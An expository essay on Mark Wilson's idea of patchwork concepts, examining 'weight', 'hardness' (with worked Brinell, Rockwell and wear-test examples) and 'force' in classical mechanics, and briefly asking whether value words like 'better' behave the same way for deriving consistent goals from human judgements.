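# Patchwork concepts: how words like "hardness" and "force" are applied, and whether value words work the same way

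## How a word's meaning is supposed to settle its use

A patchwork concept is one that people apply in several ways, each reliable for its own range of cases, with no single property underlying them all. In *Wandering Significance* (2006), the philosopher Mark Wilson argues that such concepts are common, drawing most of his examples from physics and engineering.

The everyday word "weight" is a first example. Suppose an astronaut with a mass of 70 kilograms is floating in a space station 400 kilometres up. By mass, she weighs the same as she did on the ground. By the Earth's pull, she weighs roughly a ninth less, since the pull is about 610 newtons there and about 690 at the surface. By the effort needed to hold her up inside the cabin, she weighs nothing, and a bathroom scale under her feet would read zero, because she and the scale are falling round the Earth together. Brandom (2007), in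 *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages*, a long essay on Wilson's book, uses weight to introduce Wilson's idea. Mass, gravitational pull and the work it takes to move a thing relative to its surroundings give incompatible ways of judging weight, each consistent and useful in its own domain. At any one spot on the ground, nobody has to choose between them, since all three agree about which of two suitcases is heavier.

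### The classical picture

The phrase "is hard" is a *predicate*, a word or phrase that is true or false of things. It is true of diamonds and false of butter. A predicate's *extension* is the set of all the things it is true of. A *property* is a feature that things have or lack regardless of what anyone calls them. It is natural to think that "is hard" stands for a property, hardness, and that its extension is the set of things that have that property.

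Wilson calls the worked-out form of this thought the classical picture. As Brandom lays it out, speakers at some point attach the predicate to the property (Wilson's word is "gluing"), and anyone competent with the word grasps the attachment. The attachment then determines once and for all which uses of the word will be correct in every circumstance, a commitment Wilson calls "semantic finality". Suppose a child learns "hard" from stones, table tops and boiled sweets. If the classical picture is right, what she has learned already determines whether the word applies to car tyres, toothpaste and the crust of a neutron star, even if she lacks the physics to work it out.

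According to Daniel Whiting's review of *Wandering Significance*, Wilson groups this habit of thought with several others. They include the beliefs that people acquire their basic vocabulary young and keep it largely unchanged as they learn more about the world, that an unclear concept will become clear if one thinks hard enough about it, and that philosophers have the special job of doing that thinking.

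Reviewers disagree about who holds the classical picture. Wilson models it on Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), but Milkov (2010), in the review *Mark Wilson, Wandering Significance*, thinks the German logician Gottlob Frege would have been a better target. On Milkov's reading, Russell held only that we are fully acquainted with universals (general features such as whiteness), which is a claim about knowledge, and never that we fully know our concepts. Brandom notes that Wilson reduces the classical picture to 44 theses in an appendix, and finds the result too monolithic to be more than a foil. Whiting doubts that the view is as widespread as Wilson suggests, but Ryckman (2018), in a review of Wilson's later book *Physics Avoidance*, places the classical theory still at the core of analytic philosophy. Very likely nobody accepts all 44 theses. But someone can reject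 most of them and keep semantic finality, which matters for what follows because it implies an answer for every case.

Wilson attacks the idea that a word's meaning settles its use with odd cases, two of which Whiting retells. In theory, one could supercool water until it turned into a glass, rigid but without the crystal structure of ordinary ice. Wilson thinks our everyday notion of ice would allow us to call this ice but wouldn't require it. The second case concerns rubies, whose colour depends on impurities scattered through the crystal. On some cold and dimly lit planet, the crystal might shift so that the local rubies, which would look red on Earth, reflect mostly green. We could call them red, as roses are red in the dark, or call them green, or say that they have no fixed colour. Nothing we learned when we learned "red" tells us which to say.

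Whiting disagrees, and his objections are serious. Even if a speaker cannot tell whether a word applies, there may still be a right answer, fixed by a content she has only partly grasped. I doubt that anyone can rule this out for rubies on an imaginary planet.

Weight is harder to treat that way. We know the astronaut's mass, the pull of gravity on her and the reading on the scale, and we could not learn from any further fact about her which of these is her weight.

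Whiting's other objection is that a defender of the classical picture can accept that words change meaning. On this view, speakers who extend a word to a new case either follow its established meaning or give it a new one. Whiting finds no argument against this reply in Wilson's book, which is a fair complaint. But the reply works only if the old meaning already determined whether the word applied to the new case, and it is difficult to say what in the earlier use of "ice" could have determined this for glassy water. Brandom suggests why the old meaning later seems to have settled the matter. Once a community has agreed on a use, people leave the false starts out of its history and describe the outcome as what the word's meaning had required from the start.

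### What Wilson puts in its place

Wilson argues instead that many predicates, even ordinary ones, do not stand for a single property. People apply such a predicate through *patches*, which are local ways of using it, each with its own technique and its own *domain*, the class of things to which it properly applies. The word may pick out a definite property within a patch but different properties across patches, and two patches can contradict each other. Speakers seldom notice, because the patches together look like one unified meaning, an arrangement Wilson calls a facade. He often uses hardness as an example. Engineers press, scratch or strike a sample depending on the material, and the results do not always agree.

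Wilson does not regard this as sloppiness. De Benedetto (2022), in *Frameworks, Models, and Case Studies*, a dissertation on how concepts change, explains why with the example of a cannonball. Even its flight depends on more variables than people could measure or compute. So scientists use several simplified local descriptions, each of which leaves out most of the variables, and connect them as best they can. A word used in all of these descriptions will have a slightly different role in each.

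Wilson is also dissatisfied with the best-known alternative to the classical picture. W. V. Quine and the later Wittgenstein gave up the idea that each word has its own fixed link to the world, and located meaning in a word's role within a whole theory or practice. Wilson calls this "hazy holism". In Brandom's account, he objects that talk of "use" and "practice" stops inquiry where we should examine how a particular word gets extended from one sort of case to the next. Wilson told Richard Marshall in an interview that it is a mistake to think philosophy needs a general theory of concepts. The word "concept" also shifts with its context, much as "force" does.

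Whiting worries that if the correct use of a word depends partly on people's interests and techniques, then so does what can truly be said of the world, which he finds "alarmingly anti-realist". A partial answer is that the astronaut's mass and the gravitational pull on her don't depend on anyone's interests. Interests determine only which of the two the word "weight" refers to. But that answer assumes we can pick out the underlying properties with words that are not themselves patchworks. Brandom, who admires the book far more than Whiting does, wonders what we have in mind when we speak of such properties if every predicate we use for them behaves as Wilson describes.

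### Ambiguity, vagueness, context-dependence and open texture

Long before Wilson, philosophers had terms for words that don't have a single, fixed application. A word is ambiguous if it has separate meanings, as "bank" does for rivers and for money. It is vague if it has no sharp boundary. If you remove grains from a heap one at a time, for example, no single removal makes it stop being a heap. A word is context-dependent if what it refers to varies with the setting, as "here" varies with the speaker's location. Brandom calls these notions "hopelessly crude" tools for describing how working concepts are built.

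Any two of the three notions of "weight" have inferences in common. On each of them, for instance, two identical bricks side by side weigh twice as much as one. The word is therefore not ambiguous in the way "bank" is, since nothing comparable connects a riverside with a lender. Vagueness does not explain the disagreement about the astronaut either, because it remains even when her mass and the pull on her are both stated to many decimal places. Context-dependence comes closer, but a context-dependent word like "here" follows a simple rule that every speaker knows. An engineer on the station may need both the astronaut's mass and the pull on her in the same calculation, so the setting alone does not determine which one "weight" means.

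The old labels leave out how a word's local uses are connected. Wilson compares these uses to the sheets of an atlas, which show the same Earth by different conventions. A navigator wants the Mercator projection, which suits work with a compass, while someone comparing the areas of countries wants the Hammer projection. Neither sheet is the true one, and a reader who knows the conventions can carry much, but not all, of the information from one to the other. Brandom says that ambiguity corresponds to an atlas of unrelated sheets. Calling a word merely ambiguous therefore leaves out which conclusions carry over from one use to another.

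A fourth notion, *open texture*, is nearer to Wilson's. Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who had worked closely with Wittgenstein, introduced it in 1945 as a feature of most words for things in the world: however well established a word's use, an unforeseen case may always turn up that this use does not settle. His examples, as De Benedetto reports them, include gigantic cats, friends who disappear, and a substance like gold that gives off radiation. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, describing it as "something like the possibility of vagueness". "Gold" has no troublesome borderline cases today, but it could acquire some. Stewart Shapiro and Craige Roberts sharpened the definition in 2019, saying that a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the predicate's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the predicate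 applies.

Waismann flatly denied semantic finality sixty years before *Wandering Significance*. Wilson never cites him, and De Benedetto finds no direct influence between them but reads Wilson's patches as a more fine-grained description of the same looseness. Open texture, though, concerns cases that have not yet arisen, so a word could have it even if every present use fell under a single property, whereas a patchwork already exists in how people use a word now and can be mapped.

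### From words to goals

Brandom considers how far Wilson's account applies beyond engineering. It may fit only the concepts that engineers and applied mathematicians use. It may hold of every concept we use to describe the world, and be easiest to see in engineering only because engineers have written long books about how to measure hardness. Or it may come to hold of any descriptive concept once people demand exact measurements and rules for cases far from the usual ones. He proposes law as a test, where judges and law professors have publicly extended concepts such as contract and property case by case for generations. He thinks it very likely that Wilson's account will fit these concepts too, though he says he lacks the expertise to show it.

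Wilson himself has been more careful. He told Marshall in an interview that he had deliberately avoided anything with a flavour of moral evaluation, partly because he thinks we should first understand the harmless cases in science. He also allowed that close attention to how words are applied can matter just as much in law and everyday moral judgement, but that was a remark about method. He has not gone as far as asking whether a *value concept*, one that people use to evaluate, such as fair, better or well-being, is a patchwork like weight.

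Whether value words are patchworks matters in practice to people who want to derive one consistent goal from human judgements about what is fair or better. How it would affect their project depends on what "consistent" requires, which can be stated exactly.

Suppose a town has an empty lot and three plans for it: a clinic, a park and a library. The residents' judgements are *complete* if, for any two plans, they judge at least one to be at least as good as the other. Two plans are tied if they judge each at least as good as the other. Their judgements are *transitive* if, whenever they judge one plan at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, they also judge the first at least as good as the third. A *utility function* assigns each plan a number, with higher numbers for better plans and equal numbers for tied plans.

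If the judgements are complete and transitive, such a function exists, and it is easy to build. Give each plan a score equal to the number of plans it is at least as good as, counting itself. If the residents put the clinic above the park, the park above the library and the clinic above the library, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. The recipe works for any finite list. Transitivity guarantees that a better plan is at least as good as everything the worse plan is at least as good as, and the better plan also counts itself, which the worse one cannot count. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so 100, 7 and 6 would do as well. (With infinitely many options one needs a further condition.)

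Suppose the residents prefer the clinic to the park because it would prevent more illness, the park to the library because more people would use it, and the library to the clinic because it would cost less to run. Each comparison is sensible on its own, but together they form a cycle that no utility function can represent, because the clinic's number would have to be greater than itself. Completeness can also fail. If the residents have no view about how the clinic compares with the library, any numbers assigned to the two will still imply a ranking or a tie that the residents never expressed.

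If "better" stood for having more of one measurable quantity, neither failure could occur except through error, and there would be a consistent goal to find. Mass is such a quantity, but "weighs more than" can produce inconsistent rankings if its meaning shifts between mass and scale reading. By mass, a 20-kilogram crate in orbit outweighs a 10-kilogram crate on the ground, which outweighs a 5-kilogram crate next to it. But if each crate is put on a scale where it is, the 5-kilogram crate outweighs the one in orbit. A physicist resolves this by asking which notion each comparison used. The town can ask the same question about its three plans and get three good answers, but none of them will tell it what to build.

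## Hardness: one word, several tests, several properties

Hardness is a good patchwork concept to examine in detail because people have been devising tests for it for nearly four centuries, and these tests do different things to the sample. PTB's *General facts about hardness*, a short history from Germany's national measurement institute, starts in 1640 with Barba, who assessed gemstones with a file. Réaumur scratched steel with various minerals in 1722. In 1874 Uchatius dropped a chisel onto bronzes from a height of 25 centimetres. Brinell introduced a ball test in 1900, and in 1907 Shore introduced a test that bounces a weight off steel.

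### What makes up a patch

Wilson explains patches mostly through examples. The philosopher Philipp Haueis made the notion more exact in *A Generalized Patchwork Approach to Scientific Concepts* (2021) and applied it to hardness, among other concepts. On his account, every patch has a scale and a property as well as a technique and a domain. The scale is the size of the things or processes the patch deals with. The property is the feature the technique gives information about. The technique can be a calculation or a test with an instrument.

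A hardness reading also depends on the scale of the test, which is easy to overlook. A steel ball 10 millimetres wide presses on thousands of the small crystals that make up a metal, so the reading is an average over them. A fine diamond point under a tiny load may touch a single crystal, or a particle much harder than the metal around it. Two correct readings from the same piece of steel can therefore differ widely.

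The table gives the four elements for six common tests.

| Test | Scale | Technique | Property | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinell | Dents a few millimetres wide | Press in a ball and measure the width of the dent | Resistance to permanent deformation (yield strength) | Metals, especially steel |
| Rockwell | Dents a fraction of a millimetre deep | Press in a cone or ball and measure the added depth | Resistance to permanent deformation (yield strength) | Metals and some stiff plastics |
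| Durometer | A tip that sinks up to a few millimetres | Press in a tip with a spring and read the depth under load | Resistance to squeezing (Young's modulus) | Rubbers and soft plastics |
| Dry sand wear | A worn track a few centimetres long | Grind the surface with sand and measure the loss | Resistance to abrasion (wear rate) | Metals and coatings exposed to grit |
| Mohs | A visible scratch | Draw one mineral across another | Resistance to scratching, as a rank only | Minerals and ceramics |
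| Rebound | A small impact lasting a fraction of a second | Bounce a small weight off the surface | Share of the impact energy that the surface returns | Mostly large metal parts |

### Tests that leave a dent

A paper clip springs back if you bend it slightly and stays bent if you bend it far. Engineers call the recoverable change *elastic* deformation and the lasting change *plastic* deformation. A metal's *yield strength* is the stress (force per unit area) at which lasting deformation begins.

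In the standard Brinell test, a machine pushes a ball 10 millimetres in diameter into the metal with a load of 3,000 kilograms-force, holds it there for 10 to 15 seconds and withdraws it. A technician then measures the width of the dent under a microscope. The Brinell number is the load divided by the curved area of the dent. If D is the diameter of the ball, d the width of the dent, t its depth and L the load, then

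t = (D − √(D² − d²)) / 2

HB = L / (πDt)

Suppose the dent is 4 millimetres wide. Its depth is (10 − √84) / 2, or about 0.417 millimetres, and its curved area is about 13.1 square millimetres. Dividing 3,000 by 13.1 gives a Brinell number of about 229.

That number describes a dent. The physicist David Tabor connected dents with yield strength in 1951. By his rule, the average pressure under the ball is about three times the yield stress:

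H ≈ 3Y

The factor of three arises because the surrounding metal keeps the metal under the ball from flowing sideways easily. About two thirds of the pressure squeezes that metal equally from all directions, which does not make it flow, so only the remaining third contributes to flow.

The average pressure is the load divided by the flat area of the dent's opening, which is about 12.6 square millimetres for a 4-millimetre dent. That gives 239 kilograms-force per square millimetre, or about 2,340 megapascals, and a third of that is 780 megapascals. A soft steel would begin to yield below this figure, since the ball hardens the metal as it pushes. Steelmakers also use a cruder shortcut, in which half the Brinell number gives a steel's tensile strength, the greatest stress a bar can bear before it breaks, in thousands of pounds per square inch. Here that is about 115,000 pounds per square inch,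 or 790 megapascals. Steelmakers can therefore roughly estimate a bar's strength from a dent, without pulling a bar apart.

A Rockwell machine measures depth instead of width. It first presses in a diamond cone or a small ball with a light load of 10 kilograms-force, which gets past any roughness on the surface. It then raises the load, lowers it again to the light load and records how much deeper the indenter now sits. If that extra depth is h millimetres, then

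HR = N − h / 0.002

where N is 100 for the cone and 130 for the ball. On the C scale, which engineers use for hard steels, the full load is 150 kilograms-force. The German supplier RCT, in *The Hardness of Materials*, gives about 55 on this scale for ordinary household knives and 67 for Japanese kitchen knives of a tungsten-bearing steel. Working backwards through the formula, the cone sinks 0.090 millimetres into the household knife and 0.066 into the Japanese one. The difference is about a quarter of the thickness of a sheet of paper.

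Both tests need a dent that lasts. If someone pressed Brinell's ball into a block of rubber and removed it, the rubber would spring back and the dent's width would be zero. Taken literally, the formula would then make rubber infinitely hard. The measurement would be correct, but the test doesn't apply to rubber.

### Squeezing, scratching, bouncing and grinding

Engineers measure the hardness of rubber with a durometer. A spring pushes a small tip into the material, and a dial shows how far the tip has sunk while the spring is still pressing. Readings run from 0, when the tip goes all the way in, to 100, when it does not go in at all. The reading depends mainly on *Young's modulus*, the ratio of the stress on a material to the elastic stretch or squeeze that the stress produces.

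On steel, the tip of an ordinary durometer hardly sinks, so every steel reads close to 100. A stronger spring would not help tell steels apart, because Young's modulus is nearly the same for all of them, at about 200 gigapascals. Heating and quenching a steel can triple its Brinell number while barely changing its modulus. A razor blade is much harder than an ordinary nail but about equally stiff, so "hard" does not mean "stiff" when applied to steel.

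Friedrich Mohs ranked ten minerals from talc (1) to diamond (10) using the rule that the harder of two minerals scratches the softer. His numbers give only an order, so diamond is not necessarily twice as hard as apatite, which is 5 on the scale.

Rebound tests measure how high a small weight bounces off a surface. When the weight strikes metal, some of its energy goes into making a dent, so it bounces higher off a metal that resists denting. But the height of the bounce also depends on stiffness, and the weight bounces well off springy rubber too. Rebound readings are therefore comparable only between materials of similar stiffness.

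In the dry sand test, sand runs between a turning, rubber-rimmed wheel and the sample, and the technician measures how much material the sample loses. The grains wear the surface away by cutting, ploughing or chipping it. This is a different process from pressing a smooth ball into the surface, and a material can resist one well and the other badly.

### Tests that agree

Two patches overlap where both apply to the same things. They agree there if some conversion turns every reading on one scale into the right reading on the other, with higher readings always becoming higher readings. The numbers themselves cannot be compared directly, since a Brinell number of 229 and a Rockwell number of 55 are on different scales. For any finite set of samples, such a conversion exists exactly when the two tests rank the samples in the same order, ties included, because one can then match the lowest reading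 with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on. If the tests rank even one pair in opposite orders, no such conversion exists, however carefully anyone calibrates the instruments.

Philosophers who have mapped the uses of "hardness" give nylon as an example of a material on which two tests can agree. It is stiff enough for an indenter and soft enough for a durometer, and engineers can calibrate the two instruments to give consistent values. Presumably this works because grades of nylon that resist squeezing also tend to resist denting. However, Polymer Service Merseburg, a German plastics-testing company, gives a conversion between two durometer scales, Shore A and Shore D, but says that no others exist for plastics because nobody has investigated them systematically. A laboratory can calibrate its own instruments on its own nylon, but it has no published conversion between indenter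 and durometer values to rely on.

Metals have the most complete conversions. ASTM International's *Standard Hardness Conversion Tables for Metals* (2019), which American industry uses widely, relates seven kinds of test, five based on dents and two on rebound, in ten tables. Three cover ordinary carbon, alloy and tool steels, and the others cover nickel alloys, cartridge brass, copper, alloyed white iron, wrought aluminium, and plate and sheet of austenitic stainless steel. Each table is valid only for the materials listed in it. No table relates steel to rubber, and none includes scratch or wear tests.

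According to the standard, the tests "do not all measure the same combination of material properties", so any conversion is approximate, and ASTM declines to state confidence limits for the errors. It recommends converting agreed figures, such as the minimum hardness in a contract, but avoiding the conversion of test data whenever possible. That advice would be odd if every test measured the same underlying quantity more or less accurately. Nobody tells laboratories to avoid converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, because both scales measure temperature.

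The need for separate tables also implies that two dent tests can rank materials in opposite orders. A steel and a brass might have the same Rockwell reading, while the steel has the higher Brinell number. A little cold rolling could then harden the brass just enough to raise its Rockwell reading above the steel's while its Brinell number stays below. The brass would be harder by the Rockwell test and softer by the Brinell test. Such reversals are likely to be slight, and an engineer could often ignore them.

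### Tests that disagree

Results differ more between tests that measure dents and tests that measure wear. In the philosophers' standard example, an indenter and the dry sand test give matching values for a chromium carbide knife but different values for a tool steel knife.

A steel's hardness under an indenter comes largely from carbon that dissolves in the metal during heating and stays dissolved when the steel cools quickly. Carbon can also combine with metals such as chromium or vanadium to form carbides, small particles that are much harder than the steel around them. According to Knife Steel Nerds, a website on the metallurgy of knives, carbides provide wear resistance but affect hardness only indirectly, because hardness depends on dissolved carbon. Two steels with the same Rockwell number can therefore wear at very different rates if one has more carbides.

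Materials of very different hardness can also wear at similar rates. *The Fine-Scale Structure of Special Steels*, a University of Cambridge page, describes a test in which loose grit ground the surfaces of three forms of steel: pearlite, martensite and a very fine-grained bainite. They differed hugely in indentation hardness, but all three lost material at similar rates.

Two published wear tests rank the steels D2 and S90V in opposite orders, though neither is a hardness test. D2 is an old tool steel with large carbides, and S90V is a newer one rich in vanadium. Knife Steel Nerds' *Edge Retention* (2018) reports results from a patent in which a cylinder of each steel rubbed against a cylinder of tungsten carbide. S90V scored 12 to 17 and D2 scored 1.7, so S90V resisted wear seven to ten times as well. When a pin of each steel rubbed against garnet grit with grains about 100 microns across,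 D2 resisted wear slightly better, which the article attributes to its large carbides.

So even "resistance to wear" divides into smaller patches, depending on what causes the wear. The author then asks which of the two tests better predicts how long a knife will stay sharp, and says the answer may be neither. A knife's performance also depends on the angle of its edge and the thickness of the steel behind it, which neither test measures.

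A reader could fairly object that none of this concerns hardness, since metallurgists usually reserve the word for resistance to indentation and treat wear resistance as a separate property that hardness may help predict. The Cambridge page follows this usage, as does ASTM International's *Standard Test Methods for Rockwell Hardness of Metallic Materials*, which states that Rockwell results may correlate with wear resistance. If the metallurgists are right, the dry sand test was never part of the concept, and the knives show only that two different properties don't always go together.

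The objection succeeds against the weaker examples, but it is much less convincing against the patchwork as a whole, because people call the results of Mohs's, Shore's and Rockwell's tests hardness even though the three tests respond to different properties. A metallurgist who counted only indentation as hardness would still have to choose between the durometer, which measures the depth of the indentation under load, and the Brinell test, which measures the indentation left afterwards. She would also have to say that mineralogists have been measuring something else for two centuries. She could define the word that way, but its earlier use doesn't require it.

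### Why engineers keep one word

A Taylor & Francis machine-design text says that the kind of hardness to consider depends on how a part will be used. Gears, cams, rails and axles have to resist indentation, while mineralogists and ceramicists care about scratching. The choice of test also depends on how a material is made. A steelworks needs to check many pieces quickly without ruining them, and the Brinell test does that. Makers of plastics could often use the same test but rarely do, because their products are made differently and need protection from other kinds of damage.

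One alternative is to drop the word "hardness" and speak only of Brinell numbers, durometer readings and wear rates. *Introduction to Hardness Testing*, a set of course notes from Missouri S&T, comes close to recommending this. It calls "hardness" an ambiguous term which, "when used alone, tells us little or nothing", and says that no precise definition is possible until one specifies the test.

Engineers have solved most of this problem by reporting the test with the number. For example, "125 HB 10/1500/30" means a Brinell hardness of 125, measured by pressing a 10-millimetre ball into the material with 1,500 kilograms-force for 30 seconds. The general word "hardness" then does no harm, and it still helps with new materials. It gives a laboratory that wants to know how hard a new plastic is a rough instruction to find some measurable way in which the plastic resists being pressed, cut or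 worn. Haueis calls this a general reasoning strategy.

Engineers have also tried to replace the various tests with a single one. A draft international standard of 2000 used the name "universal hardness" for the load on an indenter divided by its area of contact while the load is still on. This measure includes both elastic and plastic deformation, so it avoids the problem that Brinell's formula has with rubber. The committee later decided that "universal" could confuse people and renamed the measure Martens hardness, after a German engineer who had worked on indentation a century earlier. Some specialists hope that it will eventually make measurements from dents of every size comparable, but even then it will not show which of two steels lasts longer in sand.

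### Whether one of two things is always harder

For most pairs of materials, it is easy to say which is harder. A steel file, for example, is harder than a copper coin by every test that applies to both.

Difficulties start with materials that have intermediate properties. Brandom describes the hardness tests as connected at their edges. Starting from materials that suit one kind of test best, an engineer finds that scratching works better as materials become more brittle, and compression makes more sense as they become more malleable. Two engineers may reach different verdicts on an in-between sample if one extends the methods for brittle materials and the other extends those for malleable ones. Brandom concludes that because both methods properly apply, there need be no straightforward fact about which of two samples is harder.

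A defender of a single notion of hardness could reply with a stricter rule, under which one thing is harder than another only if every test that properly applies to both ranks it as harder. If every test applied to every material, this rule would work reasonably well. It would leave some pairs unranked, such as the steel and the cold-rolled brass, but its rankings would never form a cycle.

But the rule can break down when some tests don't apply to every material. Suppose that only a scratch test properly applies to both a certain ceramic and a certain bronze, and the ceramic scratches the bronze. Only an indentation test applies to both the bronze and a tough plastic, and the bronze dents less. Only a heavy grit test applies to both the plastic and the ceramic, and the plastic loses less material because the ceramic is brittle and chips. The applicable tests agree on each pair, yet the rule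 ranks the ceramic harder than the bronze, the bronze harder than the plastic, and the plastic harder than the ceramic. This example is invented, and it counts wear resistance as a kind of hardness, which many metallurgists would not. Without wear, the cycle would need a different third test, and the rule does not exclude the possibility of one.

An engineer choosing one of the three to line a gravel chute would use the result of the grit test, because the lining will have to withstand grit. She would not need to settle which of the three is hardest.

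## Force: how classical mechanics conceals its inconsistent parts

Engineers who report a hardness also name the test, so anyone who reads "125 HB" knows how the metal was tested. Physicists have no such custom for force. They write F and measure it in newtons whether they are discussing planets, gears or toothpaste. Students learn about all these forces in one subject, classical mechanics, which grew out of Newton's laws of motion and covers most things larger than a molecule and much slower than light. nLab's online reference entry *classical mechanics* defines the subject as the physics of point particles and rigid bodies, often with continuous media such as strings and elastic solids included. Point particles, rigid bodies and continuous media are three different accounts of what a body is. A force is a different thing in each, and the accounts contradict one another even about simple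 cases.

### Three kinds of body

A *point mass* has a mass and a position but no size. A force on it is a push or pull from another point some distance away, directed along the line between the two, as when the Earth attracts the Moon. Newton's second law governs each point separately:

ma = F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + …

Here m is the point's mass, a is its acceleration, and each F is the force from one other point. The eighteenth-century physicist Roger Boscovich suggested that all matter consists of such points, and some French physicists took up the idea in the early nineteenth century. On this view nothing touches anything, since points have no surfaces. What we call contact is a strong repulsion at short range.

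The point-mass approach gave wrong results for solids, which is one reason the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem dismissed it, as Wilson recounts in *Duhem before Breakfast*. If an ordinary solid consisted of points that pull and push along the lines between them, stretching a rod by 1 per cent would always make it a quarter of 1 per cent thinner. For steel the figure is nearer 0.3 per cent, and for rubber almost 0.5. Describing real solids takes two independent elastic constants, but the point-mass theory allows only one.

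A *rigid body* has a size and shape that never change. The effect of a force depends on where it acts on the body, which is why a door is hard to push open near its hinge. Two laws govern the body's motion. The total force equals the mass times the acceleration of the centre of mass, and the total turning effect of the forces equals the rate at which the angular momentum changes. The forces that hold the body together are whatever is needed to preserve its shape.

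Physicists often cannot calculate how rigid bodies share a load. Suppose a square table that weighs 100 newtons stands on four legs. It will stay level if diagonally opposite legs bear equal loads and the four loads add up to 100 newtons. Loads of 25 newtons on every leg satisfy both conditions, but so do loads of 50, 0, 50 and 0 going around the table. If the table and the floor are perfectly rigid, no further condition determines which loads are correct. Real legs shorten slightly under a load, and an engineer can calculate the four forces from how much each leg shortens, but this means giving up the assumption of rigidity.

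A *continuous medium* fills a region without gaps, and every part of it can change shape. Wilson stresses that such a medium needs two kinds of force. Body forces, such as gravity, act throughout its inside. Contact forces act across surfaces, including imaginary surfaces that divide one part of the inside from another. The force on a single point is zero, because a point has neither volume nor area. Physicists work instead with stress, or force per unit area, which generally depends on which way the surface faces. In a stretched rod, for example, the stress is large on a cut across the rod and zero on a cut along it. The governing equation balances forces on each tiny volume:

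density × acceleration = net contact force per unit volume + body force per unit volume

One also needs a rule that connects stress with deformation, and this rule is different for steel and water. The equation assumes that stress varies smoothly from place to place. At the tip of a perfectly sharp crack, the usual elastic equations give an infinite stress, so engineers who study fracture need something beyond those equations.

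Suppose a book that weighs 10 newtons lies on a table. If the book and table are made of point masses, repulsive forces hold the book a tiny distance above the table. If both are rigid, the table pushes up with whatever force keeps the book from sinking, and we know that force is 10 newtons only because we know the book's weight. If both are continuous, the table sags a little and presses back over the whole cover. All three accounts give 10 newtons, so someone choosing a bookshelf doesn't need to notice that they disagree about whether the book touches the table or the table bends.

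### How a textbook moves between them

Textbooks usually begin by treating objects as points. LibreTexts' *Modeling in Physics* explains that someone who wants to know only how far a car is from a town can treat the car as a dot on the map. That is harmless, but a typical course later gives the car wheels that roll, which a point cannot do, and then tyres that flatten, which a rigid body cannot do. The course uses the same letter F for force throughout.

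Wilson's best example is a derivation that takes about a page in an ordinary textbook. The author wants an equation for a vibrating string with tension T and a mass of ρ per metre, and reasons that the physics will be simpler for a very small part of it. So she considers one point of the string, which its neighbours pull left and right. But a point has no sides, so the pulls on it must be equal and opposite. They would then cancel, and a plucked string would never move.

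She therefore stretches the point into a short piece of length Δx with two ends. The string can now slope differently at each end, so the upward parts of the two pulls can differ. For small slopes, the net upward force is T times the difference between the slopes. But the short piece is still flexible, and the forces still vary along it, so she has the original problem again on a smaller scale.

At this point she assumes that the piece is rigid. The physicist Horace Lamb made the assumption explicit: the forces on a tiny element must satisfy the same conditions as they would for a rigid body. It no longer matters where inside the piece each force acts, and she can write

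T × (slope at right − slope at left) = ρΔx × acceleration

Dividing by Δx and letting the piece shrink gives

T ∂²y/∂x² = ρ ∂²y/∂t²

where y is the height of the string at place x and time t. This is the standard wave equation, and it describes a continuous, flexible string. Within a page the string has been a point, then a rigid rod, then a continuum. Some books go by way of three point masses joined by weightless threads and reach the same result. Many also assume that the string cannot stretch, though a string that really could not stretch, fixed at both ends, would never leave its straight resting position.

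The equation works very well. It implies that a string of length L sounds at a frequency of √(T/ρ)/(2L). The low E string of a guitar is about 0.65 metres long, weighs about 6.8 grams per metre and has a tension of about 78 newtons, which gives the correct frequency of 82 hertz.

A mathematician could object that bad derivations prove nothing about the theory, and Wilson would partly agree. He quotes Stuart Antman, an authority on elasticity, who complains that most modern expositions ask readers to believe "six impossible things before breakfast" and gives a rigorous derivation himself. According to Wilson, specialists in continuous media gave up the freezing trick in the twentieth century because it kept them from making progress with more complicated materials. So the wave equation is not paradoxical, but readers of the textbook derivation follow "force" through three meanings without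 objecting, because the answer comes out right. Wilson thinks the apparent equivalence of the different routes encouraged physicists of Duhem's time to believe that the internal structure of a small enough element of matter made little difference.

A grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research awards, gives a historical reason why students rarely hear about this. After about 1910, physicists and philosophers turned their attention to relativity and quantum mechanics, and physicists came to treat point masses as the whole of classical mechanics, which most of their nineteenth-century predecessors would not have accepted.

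### Two billiard balls

One cannot blame a careless textbook for what happens with billiard balls. Suppose a ball moving at 1 metre per second hits an identical ball head-on, and ignore spin and the friction of the cloth. The total momentum (mass times velocity) stays the same, so with equal masses the two final speeds must add up to 1. The *coefficient of restitution* is the speed at which the balls separate divided by the speed at which they approached. For good billiard balls it is about 0.95. If v₁ is the final speed of the moving ball and v₂ that of the ball it struck, then

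v₁ + v₂ = 1

v₂ − v₁ = 0.95

and the balls leave at 0.025 and 0.975 metres per second. They have lost about 5 per cent of their energy of motion as heat and sound, neither of which a rigid ball can contain. Someone also had to measure the 0.95, because it does not follow from the laws of rigid bodies.

A billiard player needs nothing more, but a manufacturer worried about cracked balls will ask how large the force was. If each ball has a mass of 170 grams, the struck ball gained 0.166 newton-seconds of momentum, and the average force is that amount divided by the contact time. The average force would be 166 newtons if contact lasted a thousandth of a second, and 1,660 newtons if it lasted a ten-thousandth. Rigid balls cannot flatten, so they have to change speed instantly, which no finite force can make them do.

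A collision between three balls raises a different problem. When a perfectly bouncy ball moving at 1 metre per second hits two identical balls that are touching and in line with its path, the far ball may leave at 1 metre per second, with the other two at rest. Or the first ball may rebound at a third of a metre per second while the other two leave together at two thirds. Both outcomes conserve momentum and energy, as do infinitely many between them.

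In the 1880s Heinrich Hertz worked out what happens when the bodies are elastic and flatten slightly where they meet. Crown (2004), in *Modeling the Effects of Velocity, Spin, Frictional Coefficient, and Impact Angle*, bases a model of colliding resin pool balls partly on this analysis. If δ is how much closer the centres have come since the balls first touched, the force is

F = Kδ^(3/2)

where K depends on the size and stiffness of the balls. The power is 3/2 rather than 1 because the area of contact grows as the balls flatten. To find the greatest compression, one sets the energy available for it equal to the energy stored:

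¼mv² = ⅖Kδ^(5/2)

For resin balls 57 millimetres across, with a Young's modulus of about 5.8 gigapascals, K is about 5 × 10⁸ in standard units. With this value, the centres come 0.13 millimetres closer together, contact lasts about 0.4 milliseconds, and the force peaks at about 800 newtons, roughly the weight of an 80-kilogram person.

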